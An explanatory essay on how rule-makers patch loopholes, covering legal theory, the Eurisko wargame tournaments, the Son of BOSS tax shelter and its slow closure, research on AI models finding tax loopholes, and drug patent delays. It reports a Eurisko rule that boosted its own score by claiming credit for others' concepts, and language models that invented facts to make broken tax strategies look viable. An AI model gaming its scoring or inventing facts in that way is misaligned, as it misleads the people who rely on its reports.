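# Patching loopholes after the fact, and whether the practice survives faster exploitation by AI

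## Loopholes, patches and what the cycle depends on

A loophole is a gap between the wording of a rule and what its makers meant it to achieve, which someone can use while complying with the wording. Tax codes, patent statutes, stock-exchange rulebooks and board games have loopholes. A close counterpart in software is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a program's makers did not intend. An exploit is a workable way of using a loophole or vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the rule or code that closes the gap after someone finds it.

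People who write rules rarely foresee the exploits. They mostly wait for one to appear, patch it, and wait for the next. Legislatures, courts, regulators, exchanges and software maintainers, all called "rule-makers" here, go through this patching cycle of exploit, detection, patch and search for the next exploit. The exposure window is the time from the first use of an exploit until the patch is in force where it matters. If a software company publishes a corrected version in March and a hospital installs it in August, the hospital's window stays open until August. The backlog is the set of loopholes that the rule-maker knows about but has not yet patched.

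Patching loopholes after the fact is an old practice, and it works well enough that few people think of it as a practice. A newer question is whether it would still work if AI systems searched for the loopholes. The security technologist Bruce Schneier has warned that they could find and use loopholes faster than rule-makers can respond.

"Rule" also has a narrower sense, in which lawyers contrast it with "standard". A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a judge to decide later. Someone who drives at just under the limit on black ice complies with the speed limit but violates the standard. Because the wording of a standard is closer to its purpose, many tax systems back up their specific provisions with a general anti-avoidance rule, a law that lets authorities cancel a tax advantage gained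 by an abusive arrangement even if it fits the wording of every specific rule. The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what a standard forbids until a judge has ruled.

### Why rule-makers wait for the exploit

H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of the limits of foresight in law in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Nobody can govern a large group by giving each member separate directions, so law has to use general words for classes of people, acts and things. These words have clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and Hart called this their open texture. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its drafters had cars and buses in mind, and it is unclear whether the rule also bans a child's electric toy car.

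Hart traced the difficulty to two handicaps. The first is ignorance of fact. The people who wrote the park rule did not know that toy cars would come along. If the world had only a finite number of features, and people knew every way in which these could combine, a legislator could provide for everything in advance, but, Hart wrote, "plainly this world is not our world". The second handicap, indeterminacy of aim, is more awkward for loopholes. The rule's drafters never decided how much quiet they would give up for how much children's fun, because the question had not come up, so there may be no settled purpose for the toy car to defeat. People who call something a loophole are claiming to know what the rule was for, but sometimes nobody decides that until the rule is patched.

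Bix (1991) points out in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart considered open texture an advantage, because it leaves room to interpret a rule sensibly in situations its drafters did not foresee. Someone with an exploit usually wants the rule read literally instead, and for as long as possible.

Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete law*, build a theory of institutions on much the same observation. They call a law complete when it states every relevant application so plainly that officials could enforce it literally once they had the evidence. They argue that no law meets that test, and that laws fall further short of it than contracts do, because a contract binds a few parties for a limited time, whereas a statute binds everybody, across far more varied situations, often for decades. A legislature could narrow the gaps by writing a separate law for each case, as nineteenth-century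 parliaments did when they chartered companies one at a time. But every later change then needs another act, the practice invites lobbying, and nobody else gets a rule to plan by.

Their best illustration is the theft of electricity. German law defined theft as taking an asset out of another person's possession. In the late nineteenth century, some people connected their homes to the power lines without paying. The German Supreme Court held that electricity was not an asset in that sense and acquitted, because extending the provision by analogy would have broken the principle that there can be no punishment without a law. In April 1900 the legislature patched the criminal code with a new provision on appropriating energy. The same principle prevented the patch from applying to anyone who had tapped a line before it was enacted.

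English and American courts had more freedom to develop the law. They asked only whether someone could appropriate the thing, and they convicted. New York later replaced the narrow wording with a broad offence of "theft of services". But Pistor and Xu report that an English appeal court refused in 1993 to extend the electricity cases to people who had fraudulently used telephone lines. The concept of theft had been close to complete for centuries, but it needed updating each time an invention created something new that people could steal.

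Legislatures, courts and regulators can all repair loopholes. Legislatures act in advance and typically take years to revise a statute. Courts can adapt the law case by case, but only when someone brings a case, usually after the harm has happened. Regulators can watch, change the rule and stop the conduct on their own initiative, which makes them expensive. Pistor and Xu conclude that a regulator is worth the expense when officials can describe the harmful conduct in standard terms and the harm would spread to many people. They assume that all three bodies want what is best for society, and they set aside corruption and regulatory capture (when an industry comes to steer its own regulator). That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of incompleteness in the law, but it leaves out a common reason loopholes stay open, which is that influential people want to keep them.

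Foresight is costly as well as limited. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while judges decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, and also more to obey because people have to guess what the judge will decide. People are also more likely to act on the law when they can easily look up what it requires. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question, and restates this distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be crude, and a standard can become intricate once judges have filled it in.

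How often a situation arises largely determines whether it is worth deciding in advance how the law should treat it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that deciding in advance takes officials 1,000 hours, and that judging a case afterwards takes 20 hours longer than applying a ready-made rule. Deciding in advance then saves time once there are more than 50 cases. If the situation may never come up, the work is not worth doing, and a sensible legislature leaves it alone. Some of what looks like poor foresight is therefore a reasonable way to save officials' time. For loopholes, the number of cases is the least reliable part of this calculation, because an exploit that works attracts imitators. A situation that hardly ever came up last year can come up every day this year, and a rule-maker who left it open for good reasons then has a bad rule.

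### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleets

A wargame tournament in the early 1980s went through the whole cycle twice. Douglas Lenat, in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), describes how Eurisko, a program he had written at Stanford University, came to design the winning fleet. The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits to build a fleet of up to 100 ships. The rules ran to about 200 pages, and each ship had some 50 parameters. Battles took little tactical skill, so fleet design mostly decided the contest. The game's designers had concluded from their own optimisation model that the best fleet was about twenty giant ships, and most entrants brought something close to that.

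Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between versions, compared the winner with the loser, and framed general design rules that would have favoured the winner. Those rules then limited the next round of alterations. The program ran overnight, and each morning Lenat reviewed the output, deleted the design rules he thought wrong and raised the ratings of those he liked. By 1983 this had taken 1,300 hours of computing. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of simulated battles before the first tournament at about 10,000, at two to thirty minutes each, which is consistent with that total.

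The resulting fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and thickly armoured, with many small missile weapons and none of the enormous guns that other players bought. In a typical battle against twenty ships, the fleet lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange and sank five. After the second exchange it had 70 ships left to the enemy's 11, and after two more it had 46 to the enemy's 1. The fleet won the six-round tournament at San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981, although no one connected with the program had played the game before.

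Lenat admits that little of this would interest an admiral. He writes that the program had found loopholes and accidental interactions among the rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko's designs therefore needed 99 crew and carried 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most ships carried a single laser only to absorb damage, since under the rules even a nearly useless weapon could take a hit. The fleet also had one tiny, very agile ship that no ordinary opponent could hit. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if the battle went badly, the repair rules allowed him to leave the small ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and start again as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

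Lenat was not the only player to find the weak spot. He mentions that second place went to a similar, less extreme fleet. Housman's (1982) draft of rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, provides independent evidence. Looking back over the first year of tournaments, Housman noted that the winners had been the "Rocks" and the nuclear missile, where many people had expected sleek star destroyers, and that some games had run for hundreds of turns without a result. His proposals read almost like a list of the features of Lenat's fleet: drop the repair rules for tournament play, give every shot at an "impossible to hit" ship some small chance, and end the advantage of buying single weapons to absorb damage.

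Two colleagues, who signed only with initials, annotated the draft, and their notes show how hard it is to write a patch without creating a new problem. One saw that a new rule for raids behind enemy lines might let a player hide a huge warship between two small fighters. The other expected a change to the big guns to cause disputes because of how it would interact with the way players resolved combat. Housman had already tried the changes in consolation rounds, so they had been tested more than many statutes are.

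Lenat reports that the organisers did prohibit repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Many of his best designs were now illegal or useless, but Eurisko's general rules of thumb still applied. One was that the right choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme but not quite at it. Eurisko used this rule to produce a fleet that was in some ways the reverse of its predecessor, made up of very fast ships with no armour. One type had practically no defence, and it made the finalist resign before a shot was fired. The fleet won the 1982 tournament. The patch had closed the exploit but left Eurisko able to find others, and by Lenat's account the new rules also created a different set of useful interactions.

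Sources differ on how the story ends. In the popular version, which Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg retell on the Alignment Forum, the organisers changed the rules a week before the 1982 event and, after Lenat won again, told him that they would cancel the competition if he came back. Lenat mentions no such threat in his 1983 paper. He expects another round of changes for July 1983, including a ban on drop-tanks (fuel tanks that a ship can jettison), and looks forward to the challenge. A year later, he told Johnson that the organisers had "basically asked us not to compete again" and would end the tournaments if he entered and won. The two accounts can both be true if the request came after he had finished the paper, but Lenat is the only source for the request.

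Lenat may have had more than a week's notice of the patches. He told Johnson that the *final* rules came out a week or so before the event, but a Stanford computer archive holds Housman's draft in a file dated 4 February 1982, in a directory that bears Lenat's initials. If the file was his, he had known for five months roughly what the patches would cover. The draft does not prove what the organisers adopted, and players have not settled the matter since. Pete, who tried to reconstruct the tournaments on a Traveller forum some 35 years later, found that accounts differed and could only guess that special rules probably applied in 1982.

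Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. He says the program produced all the innovative designs, while he weeded out errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. Sceptics think even 40 per cent is too much credit for the program. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Lenat had a program to promote and probably won the tournament himself, using Eurisko to save himself tedious calculation. The split hardly matters for the patching cycle, since the organisers faced the same exploits either way. It does matter to anyone who wants to cite the 1981 win as an early case of a machine finding loopholes unaided, which it was not.

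Lenat also found an exploit inside his own program. Eurisko scored each of its rules of thumb partly by how useful their products turned out to be. Johnson writes that one new rule's score kept climbing until Lenat investigated. The rule only searched for the highest-rated concepts in the system and entered its own name as their creator.

### The arithmetic of harm, backlog and convergence

In San Mateo, people lost only a wargame, but elsewhere the losses are real. Patching can come too late in different ways, and simple arithmetic helps distinguish them. All the numbers here are made up for illustration.

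Take one loophole. If $u$ people use it, each does harm worth $h$ per day, the exposure window lasts $d$ days and the victims later recover $r$, then the net harm is

$$H = u \times h \times d - r.$$

If 500 people use a loophole for 300 days and each does 40 dollars of harm a day, the gross harm is 6 million dollars. If courts recover 1 million, 5 million remains. If ten times as many people use the loophole, the rule-maker has to close it within 30 days to keep the gross harm at 6 million.

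In practice $u$ grows, so a late patch allows more harm than the formula suggests. Suppose the number of users doubles every month for six months. If the first month's harm is 1, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. A patch one month sooner would have prevented 32 of that, more than half the total.

Now suppose finders report 80 loopholes a year and the rule-maker has time to close only 10. The backlog grows by 70 a year and reaches 210 after three years. Clearing it would then take another 21 years, even if no new reports came in. The backlog matters little if each year's ten worst loopholes cause nearly all the harm and the rule-maker can tell which ten they are. It is a serious problem if the harm is spread evenly or the list of open loopholes leaks.

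The last sum concerns patches that open new loopholes. Start with $N$ loopholes and suppose that each patch opens $q$ new ones on average. Closing the original $N$ produces $qN$ more, closing those produces $q^2N$, and so on. When $q$ is below 1 the series has a finite total:

$$N + qN + q^2N + \dots = \frac{N}{1-q}.$$

Twenty original loopholes lead to 40 in all when $q$ is 0.5, and to 200 when $q$ is 0.9. When $q$ is 1, every round of patches opens another 20, without end. Above 1, each round opens more than the last, and at 1.2 the tenth round opens about 124. Patching can take a long time even when $q$ is below 1. At 0.9, the 22nd round is the first to open fewer than two new loopholes, and a legislature that amends the law once a year would take 22 years to reach it.

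There is some reason to worry about $q$ in long rulebooks. The loopholes in Traveller came largely from interactions among rules, and a new clause in a book of 100 rules can interact with each of the 100 already there, though most of those pairs are harmless. $q$ is also hard to measure, because a rule-maker who sees a new exploit after a patch cannot easily tell whether the patch created the loophole or it was already there unnoticed. The distinction matters because a stock of old loopholes runs down as people patch them, but patching never ends if it creates at least one new loophole for every one it closes.

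### Five conditions

Waiting for someone to exploit a loophole and then patching it is a sensible way to maintain rules as long as five conditions hold. Faster exploitation can break any one of them without breaking the other four, so each is worth examining separately.

1. People notice the exploits. Tournament directors who watch the final can hardly miss one. An authority that sees only paperwork, in which every line complies with the rules, may miss it for years, and the exposure window runs the whole time.
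2. Exploits arrive no faster than the rule-maker can fix them. This is a matter of rates, and a rule-maker who does excellent work on ten loopholes a year still fails it if 80 come in and the other 70 do real damage.
3. Patches hold. The original exploit stops working, users cannot revive it with a small variation, and $q$ stays below 1 by a decent margin.
4. The harm stays bearable during the exposure window. Power companies could live with some stolen electricity until 1900. Pistor and Xu give medicines, nuclear power stations and aviation safety as fields where the expected harm is too great to wait for a court to act afterwards.
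5. The victims can recover their losses. A tax authority can sometimes reassess an old return and an exchange can sometimes cancel a trade, but if the money has gone for good, or the loss was never one of money, a perfect patch protects only the next victim.

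## Tax shelters: closing schemes after they are sold

In the late 1990s, American accountants, lawyers and bankers began to sell tax shelters as ready-made products. A tax shelter is an arrangement that people enter mainly to reduce their tax. Advisers had traditionally waited for clients to ask for help, but these promoters designed a scheme first and then looked for rich people who could use it. Hundreds of people could therefore be using the same clever reading of the law within a year or two.

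One of these products was Son of BOSS, the successor to a shelter named BOSS ("Bond and Option Sales Strategies"). According to a 2006 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option*, Son of BOSS users understated their tax by more than $6 billion. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) eventually closed the scheme and got much of the money back.

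### A loss that nobody suffered

Americans who sell an asset pay tax on the difference between the price and their "basis", which is roughly what the asset cost them. A higher basis means a smaller taxable gain or a larger deductible loss. A partner's share in a partnership also has a basis, which goes up when the partner puts property into the partnership and down when the partnership takes over one of the partner's liabilities. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, summarised Son of BOSS as a shelter in which taxpayers counted the increase and ignored the decrease.

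Suppose an investor pays $1,000,000 for call options, which give her the right to buy a currency at a fixed price. She also sells nearly identical options for $990,000, which obliges her to deliver the currency if the buyer asks for it. The two positions nearly cancel out, and her net cost is $10,000. She puts both into a partnership, which takes over the obligation. Her share is worth about $10,000, but she claims a tax basis of $1,000,000, on the theory that the obligation is too uncertain to count as a liability. She then sells the share for $10,000 and reports a loss of $990,000.

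If she has just sold a family business at a gain of $990,000, the loss cancels the gain on her tax return. At the 20 per cent rate then applied to long-term capital gains, she saves $198,000, and her only cost is the promoter's fees.

Her theory had some basis in law. The IRS conceded in *Assumption of Partner Liabilities* (2003) that neither the statute nor the regulations defined "liabilities" for this purpose. Courts and IRS rulings had excluded certain obligations from the term, mainly those whose payment would later produce a deduction. Promoters applied that exclusion to obligations that investors had taken on only to create a loss.

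In another version, a bank lent the investor money at an inflated interest rate and in return labelled part of the loan a "premium" instead of principal. The Tax Adviser's *Tax Shelter Transactions Disregarded* (2009) gives the figures for Cary Patterson and Harold Nix, lawyers who had each earned about $30 million from litigation against tobacco companies. Each man put $1.5 million of his own money into a partnership, along with a $66.7 million bank loan. The bank labelled only $41.7 million of the loan as principal. Each subtracted only that part, claiming a basis of 1.5 + 66.7 − 41.7 = $26.5 million, and later claimed a loss of more than $25 million.

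A slightly different version erased a gain instead of producing a loss. The investor put an asset that had risen in value into the partnership and took it back with the inflated basis, so the gain disappeared. The IRS (2003) told its lawyers that two of their legal arguments would not work against this version because both applied only to losses.

### From notice to regulation to courtroom

Some promoters were almost certainly selling Son of BOSS before the IRS closed the original BOSS shelter, which used company shares, with a notice in December 1999. The notice came out only weeks before the end of that year, yet the IRS (2005) placed the marketing of Son of BOSS in "the late 1990s and 2000", and The Tax Adviser (2012) describes a dispute over an inflated basis on the 1999 return of a company named Home Concrete. These dates only partly fit what IRS officials told TIGTA's auditors, that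 promoters came up with Son of BOSS to get round the notice. The patch may simply have sent more buyers to an exploit that was already available.

The IRS responded on 11 August 2000 (Tax Notes, 2000) with *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000), better known as Notice 2000-44. In it, the IRS described the option and loan versions, declared that the losses were not deductible, and threatened penalties. It also made Son of BOSS a "listed transaction", a publicly identified tax avoidance scheme that promoters and users must report. But a notice only states how the IRS interprets the law, so changing the law required Congress or a regulation.

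| Date | Step | Time since 18 October 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2000 | IRS issues Notice 2000-44 | 10 months |
| 21 December 2000 | Congress closes a similar scheme for companies and orders rules for partnerships | 1 year 2 months |
| 24 June 2003 | Temporary regulations for partnerships take effect | 3 years 8 months |
| 5 May 2004 | IRS offers a settlement | 4 years 7 months |
| 26 May 2005 | Final regulations take effect | 5 years 7 months |
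| 31 January 2007 | A trial court rules against Patterson and Nix | 7 years 3 months |
| 15 May 2009 | The Fifth Circuit upholds that ruling | 9 years 7 months |

The first sale is hard to date, so the exposure window in the table starts on 18 October 1999, the cut-off that Congress set for the new partnership rules. It ends 1,345 days later, when the temporary regulations took effect, and the true figure is probably somewhat higher. But most buyers had bought and used the shelter long before then. If marketing did fade after 2000, the notice and its threat of penalties did more to end sales than the change in the law.

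The notice did not stop everyone. Tax Notes reports that the investors in the *Fidelity International* case bought their offsetting options after the notice came out. The IRS complained in 2003 that some taxpayers were still relying on the old reading after Congress had acted.

The patch of December 2000 also contained a possible loophole. To spare ordinary business deals, Congress had made an exception for cases in which nearly all the assets associated with a liability moved with it. A Son of BOSS investor who transferred both sets of options might have tried to use that exception. The IRS withdrew the exception for these transactions in the 2003 regulations.

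Those regulations applied to transactions as far back as October 1999 and were meant to deny investors a benefit they had already claimed. Tax law allows retroactive patches more readily than criminal law, which barred Germany from retroactively punishing people who had tapped power lines before 1900. The final version of the regulations appeared in the Federal Register as *Assumption of Partner Liabilities* (2005).

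### Finding the users and getting the money back

Finding the people who had already used the loophole was harder for the IRS than closing it for the future. According to TIGTA's auditors, the transactions ran through several partnerships, and investors spread the losses over different parts of their returns, among legitimate items. The IRS warned in its notice that some promoters also advised clients to offset the gains and losses inside a trust, so that only a small net figure appeared on the personal return. Officials who screened returns one at a time were unlikely to spot the pattern. The agency first learned of the shelter from irregularities in a few examinations and from a confidential informant, and then investigated 36 promoters to get lists of their customers.

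TIGTA analysed 1,958 returns and found that even after the IRS had identified an investor, it took an average of 877 days to assess the tax. More than half of that time passed before an examiner opened the case. The true average is higher, because 369 examinations were unfinished when the auditors stopped counting. The IRS normally has three years (1,095 days) to assess a return, so an 877-day average left it about seven months to identify an investor.

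By July 2005 investors had already avoided $21.9 million in tax on 71 returns because of the time limit. The IRS replied that the cases were not typical because it had deliberately held them back while it worked out its legal arguments. That is a fair reason not to apply the average to other shelters, but a new kind of scheme will usually need similar legal work.

The IRS could not litigate thousands of cases one by one, so in May 2004 it offered a settlement. Investors had to give up all their claimed losses and, unless they had already disclosed the transaction, pay a penalty of 10 or 20 per cent. In return they could deduct the fees they had paid promoters. Anyone who refused faced a 40 per cent penalty. The IRS reported in *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* (2004) that more than 1,500 taxpayers had applied by the June deadline. By March 2005 it had collected $3.2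 billion from 1,165 people, one of whom paid more than $100 million.

The total later reached about $4 billion, according to FA Magazine's *Tax Problems Plague Son of Boss Participants*. That figure includes interest and penalties, while the $6 billion leaves out interest, so the settlement recovered less than two-thirds of the unpaid tax. The IRS was still pursuing about 750 taxpayers outside the settlement in July 2005, as it reported in *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative* (2005). The government, and so other taxpayers, had gone without the money for years.

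The IRS never recovered some of the lost tax. It had argued that an inflated basis gave it six years to assess the tax instead of three, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Home Concrete & Supply* (2012). SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Home Concrete & Supply, LLC* notes that the ruling made it too late for the IRS to pursue a large group of people who had used similar deals. McDermott's *Statute of Limitation* explains that Congress rewrote the time limit in 2015. That was more than fifteen years after the schemes were first sold.

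### Judging the substance

If a notice takes ten months and a regulation nearly four years, patching each scheme separately gives promoters a long head start. Governments have therefore added remedies that do not require anyone to identify the scheme in advance.

Since *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), American courts have been able to reject tax schemes that follow the wording of a statute but have no business purpose. Evelyn Gregory wanted valuable shares that her company owned, without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it after six days and took the shares. She called this a corporate reorganisation, which the law taxed more lightly. The Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the wording of the statute but ruled against her, because the new company had no business purpose and the transaction was not what Congress had meant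 by a reorganisation.

Later courts built this into the economic substance doctrine, under which a judge can ignore a transaction that has no significant effect except to save tax. The case of Patterson and Nix shows how much difference the doctrine makes. The trial judge at first accepted their reading of the wording, agreeing that the loan premium did not count as a liability under the law in force at the time. After a full trial he disallowed the losses anyway, because the transactions offered no reasonable possibility of profit. The promoter and the bank had never intended to use the loans for serious currency trading. The US Department of Justice announced the appeal ruling in *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit Joins Other Circuits* (2009) and claimed that every appeals court to rule on Son of BOSS deductions had rejected them.

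The doctrine worked when the specific rule had failed, but very slowly. The ruling came in 2007, and The Tax Adviser lists this as the first Son of BOSS case that a court decided. The doctrine was more than 60 years old when promoters began to sell the shelter, and it did not deter them. A rule that applies only after an audit and a trial is a weak deterrent if most buyers expect never to be audited.

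Congress tried to strengthen the deterrent in 2010 by writing the doctrine into the tax code. A transaction must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. A transaction that fails carries a 20 per cent penalty, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose it, and a lawyer's favourable opinion is no defence. Some judges had already been strict about such opinions. The Journal of Accountancy's *Economic Substance Redux* (2008) describes a case in which the court upheld penalties against a family that was selling a door manufacturer at a $450 million gain, even though the family had relied on tax lawyers' advice.

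### Finding out sooner

Britain introduced the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS) in 2004 to detect schemes sooner. Promoters must report certain types of scheme to the tax authority within days of offering them to clients. The authority gives each scheme a number, which users put on their tax returns. Officials can therefore learn about a scheme before anyone files a return that uses it, and can find its users without an informant.

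In 2012 Britain's National Audit Office found that DOTAS had helped the government change the law sooner. But promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and the tax authority had a backlog of about 41,000 open cases involving individuals and small businesses. Disclosure also depends on promoters being honest, and those who sell the worst schemes have the most reason not to disclose them. In 2014 Parliament gave the tax authority the power to require users of disclosed schemes to pay the disputed tax up front, so they no longer gain from holding the money during a long dispute.

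Britain added a general anti-avoidance rule in 2013. The rule treats an arrangement as abusive only if nobody could reasonably regard entering into it as a reasonable course of action, which is a deliberately high bar. Officials must put a case to an independent panel before they use the rule. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, on a scheme that paid employees in gold. With so few cases in the early years, the rule's main effect, if it has one, must be to deter promoters from selling schemes, and schemes that were never sold are very hard to count.

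### The price of uncertainty

The usual objection to all such standards is that people should be able to know what tax they owe before they act. A company planning a merger cannot easily ask a court whether its reasons are substantial enough, and officials may use a vague power against deals that are merely unusual.

David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, offered the best-known reply in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) and *Ten Truths About Tax Shelters* (2002). He argued that a tax law made only of rules would be less certain than it looks. Rare transactions become common once they save tax, so drafters have to write rules for all of them, and the law becomes so complicated that nobody is sure what it means. A standard against abuse lets drafters keep the rules simple and leave the rare transactions to a judge. He added that tax planning of this kind produces nothing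 of value to society, so little is lost if uncertainty deters it.

This argument seems right for Son of BOSS, which had hardly any purpose beyond the tax loss. It is weaker when an ordinary business deal happens to resemble a shelter, because the uncertainty can discourage useful deals. The risk also does not always fall on the person who designed the scheme. The courts accepted that Patterson and Nix had honestly hoped to make money on currencies, but the two men lost their deductions because of what the promoter and the bank intended.

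### Computers that search for shelters

Expensive human advisers devised all of these schemes. Researchers have begun to test whether computers can find shelters too, and they hope tax authorities will use the results first.

One way to look for tax loopholes is to turn the law into a program and search it. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) did this in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* with a small selection of tax and company laws, which they translated into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their simulation starts with an American company that owns a patent. At each step the company can set up a subsidiary, license the patent or, once only, transfer it, if local law allows the move. A search program tries sequences of moves, exploring widely at first and gradually concentrating on those that leave the most profit after tax.

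The researchers then compared the plans that earned revenue in all four of the markets they modelled: the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. The plans were economically the same business, so under a neutral tax law they would have made roughly the same profit. Instead, profits dropped sharply from one group of plans to the next, and each drop pointed to a different tax structure. Plans in the most profitable group used one Dutch provision 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program searched for rules that identified the profitable plans and produced the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a famous scheme in which an Irish company with managers in Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it on to the rest of the group.

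The result shows that the method can work, but the researchers knew the answer in advance and had chosen laws that contained it. They also fixed each country's revenue and left out almost everything else a real company has to consider. The learned rules were imperfect, with a reported F1 score of 0.743, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. That score fits the other figures only if the paper has swapped its labels for sensitivity and specificity, in which case the rules caught about two-thirds of the profitable plans. The researchers see the main obstacle as translating each legal provision into code, a task for which the language models they tried were not reliable enough.

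Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, skipped the translation and gave language models the legal text. They collected 36 known American tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's register of listed transactions. Each took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to reconstruct, because details are deliberately left out of public descriptions. The researchers then asked the models to check strategies, fill in missing steps, and devise strategies from scratch.

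For the checking task, the researchers asked the models both whether a strategy was "correct" and whether it was merely "viable". A viable strategy has enough legal support to protect a taxpayer who discloses it from penalties, even though it might fail in court. The researchers also gave the models a version of each strategy with one step changed so that it could not work. The table shows the number of "yes" answers out of 36 when the prompt did not include the lawyer's analysis.

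| Model | Real strategy is viable | Real strategy is correct | Broken strategy is viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 35 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 36 | 26 | 31 |

A competent tax lawyer would have answered "no" to every broken strategy. The models leaned heavily towards "yes", and at first they invented facts that would make a broken strategy work. When the researchers asked whether the broken strategies were *correct*, the three stronger models answered "no" every time. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had reworded the altered steps until they got that result.

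The models did only moderately well at filling in a missing step, and the best matched the original in slightly over half the cases. To test whole strategies, the researchers gave o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the relevant law, the client's situation and the goal. A tax expert gave full marks to a quarter of the 72 strategies, 11 of o1-preview's 36 and 7 of Claude's 36. Both models were several generations old by 2026, so newer ones can probably do better.

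One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of financial bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of an investment fund that holds a straddle with $1,000,000 at stake on each side. The fund closes the losing side, and the taxpayer claims $900,000 of the loss. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side, and the taxpayer reports only $100,000 of the gain. The taxpayer can deduct a net loss of $800,000, although the straddle broke even. Congress had restricted straddles to stop people from claiming the loss in one year and postponing the gain, and this version avoids the restriction by closing both sides in the same year. The other investors still have to report most of the gain,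 so the plan saves tax overall only if they pay a lower rate or no tax.

The researchers found no earlier trace of the idea in court decisions or IRS documents. Since advisers keep their plans secret, it may still have existed in somebody's files.

For now, the difficult part is telling good strategies from bad ones. When models graded the generated strategies, their marks correlated only weakly with the expert's, at 0.30 to 0.48 for the three stronger models. A tax authority that used models to look for loopholes would need expensive lawyers to sort through the output. A promoter would too, but could apply a lower standard. The authority needs to know whether a scheme would survive in court, while the promoter needs one that looks viable and clients who do not expect an audit. Faster design would also put the most pressure on the slowest part of the Son of BOSS case, the 877 days officials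 needed for each return. A court can use the same doctrine against a hundred variations of a scheme, but officials still have to examine every taxpayer who used one.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues knew that their work could help either side. They published only five of the 36 strategies, to keep the rest out of future training data and away from people who want to use AI to craft shelters. They shared the full set with researchers at the IRS.

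## Drug patents: four decades of amending one law

Tax shelters tend to last only a few years, but some loopholes in American drug law have stayed open for decades. Many of them come from the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which governs how generic drugs (cheap copies of existing medicines) can compete with the originals.

Under the Act, a generic company can rely on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) finding that the brand-name drug is safe and effective, instead of repeating the original clinical trials. It must show only that its copy acts the same way in the body. In return, brand companies can get back some of the patent time they lose while waiting for approval, and they get an automatic delay when a generic company challenges their patents.

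The brand company lists its patents in an FDA register called the Orange Book. A generic company that wants to sell before those patents expire must declare that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them, and notify the brand company. If the brand company sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot approve the generic for 30 months, unless the patents expire or a court rules for the generic company first. This "30-month stay" begins without a judge having to decide whether the lawsuit has merit. To encourage challenges, the Act also gives the first challenger 180 days as the only independent generic on the market.

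Generics rose from 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 to about 90 per cent by the 2020s, so the bargain has largely worked. A single stay did little harm at first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that the FDA took about 25 months to approve a generic even when nobody sued, and that trial courts took about as long to decide a patent case.

### Listing another patent

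Brand companies could prolong the delay by listing patents late. If a new patent appeared in the Orange Book after a generic company had applied, the generic company had to make a new declaration, and the brand company could sue again and start another 30-month delay. The FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002) covers 104 drugs and identifies eight whose makers did this, the first two in 1996. The extra delays ranged from 4 to 40 months.

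GlaxoSmithKline, for example, stacked delays to generic versions of its antidepressant Paxil. The patent on Paxil's active ingredient had expired before the FDA approved the drug in 1992, but the company held another on a crystalline form that contains some water. When the generic company Apotex applied in March 1998, GlaxoSmithKline sued over that patent and obtained a stay until about November 2000. It then listed nine more patents and sued over four of them. Together, the five overlapping stays lasted about 65 months instead of 30.

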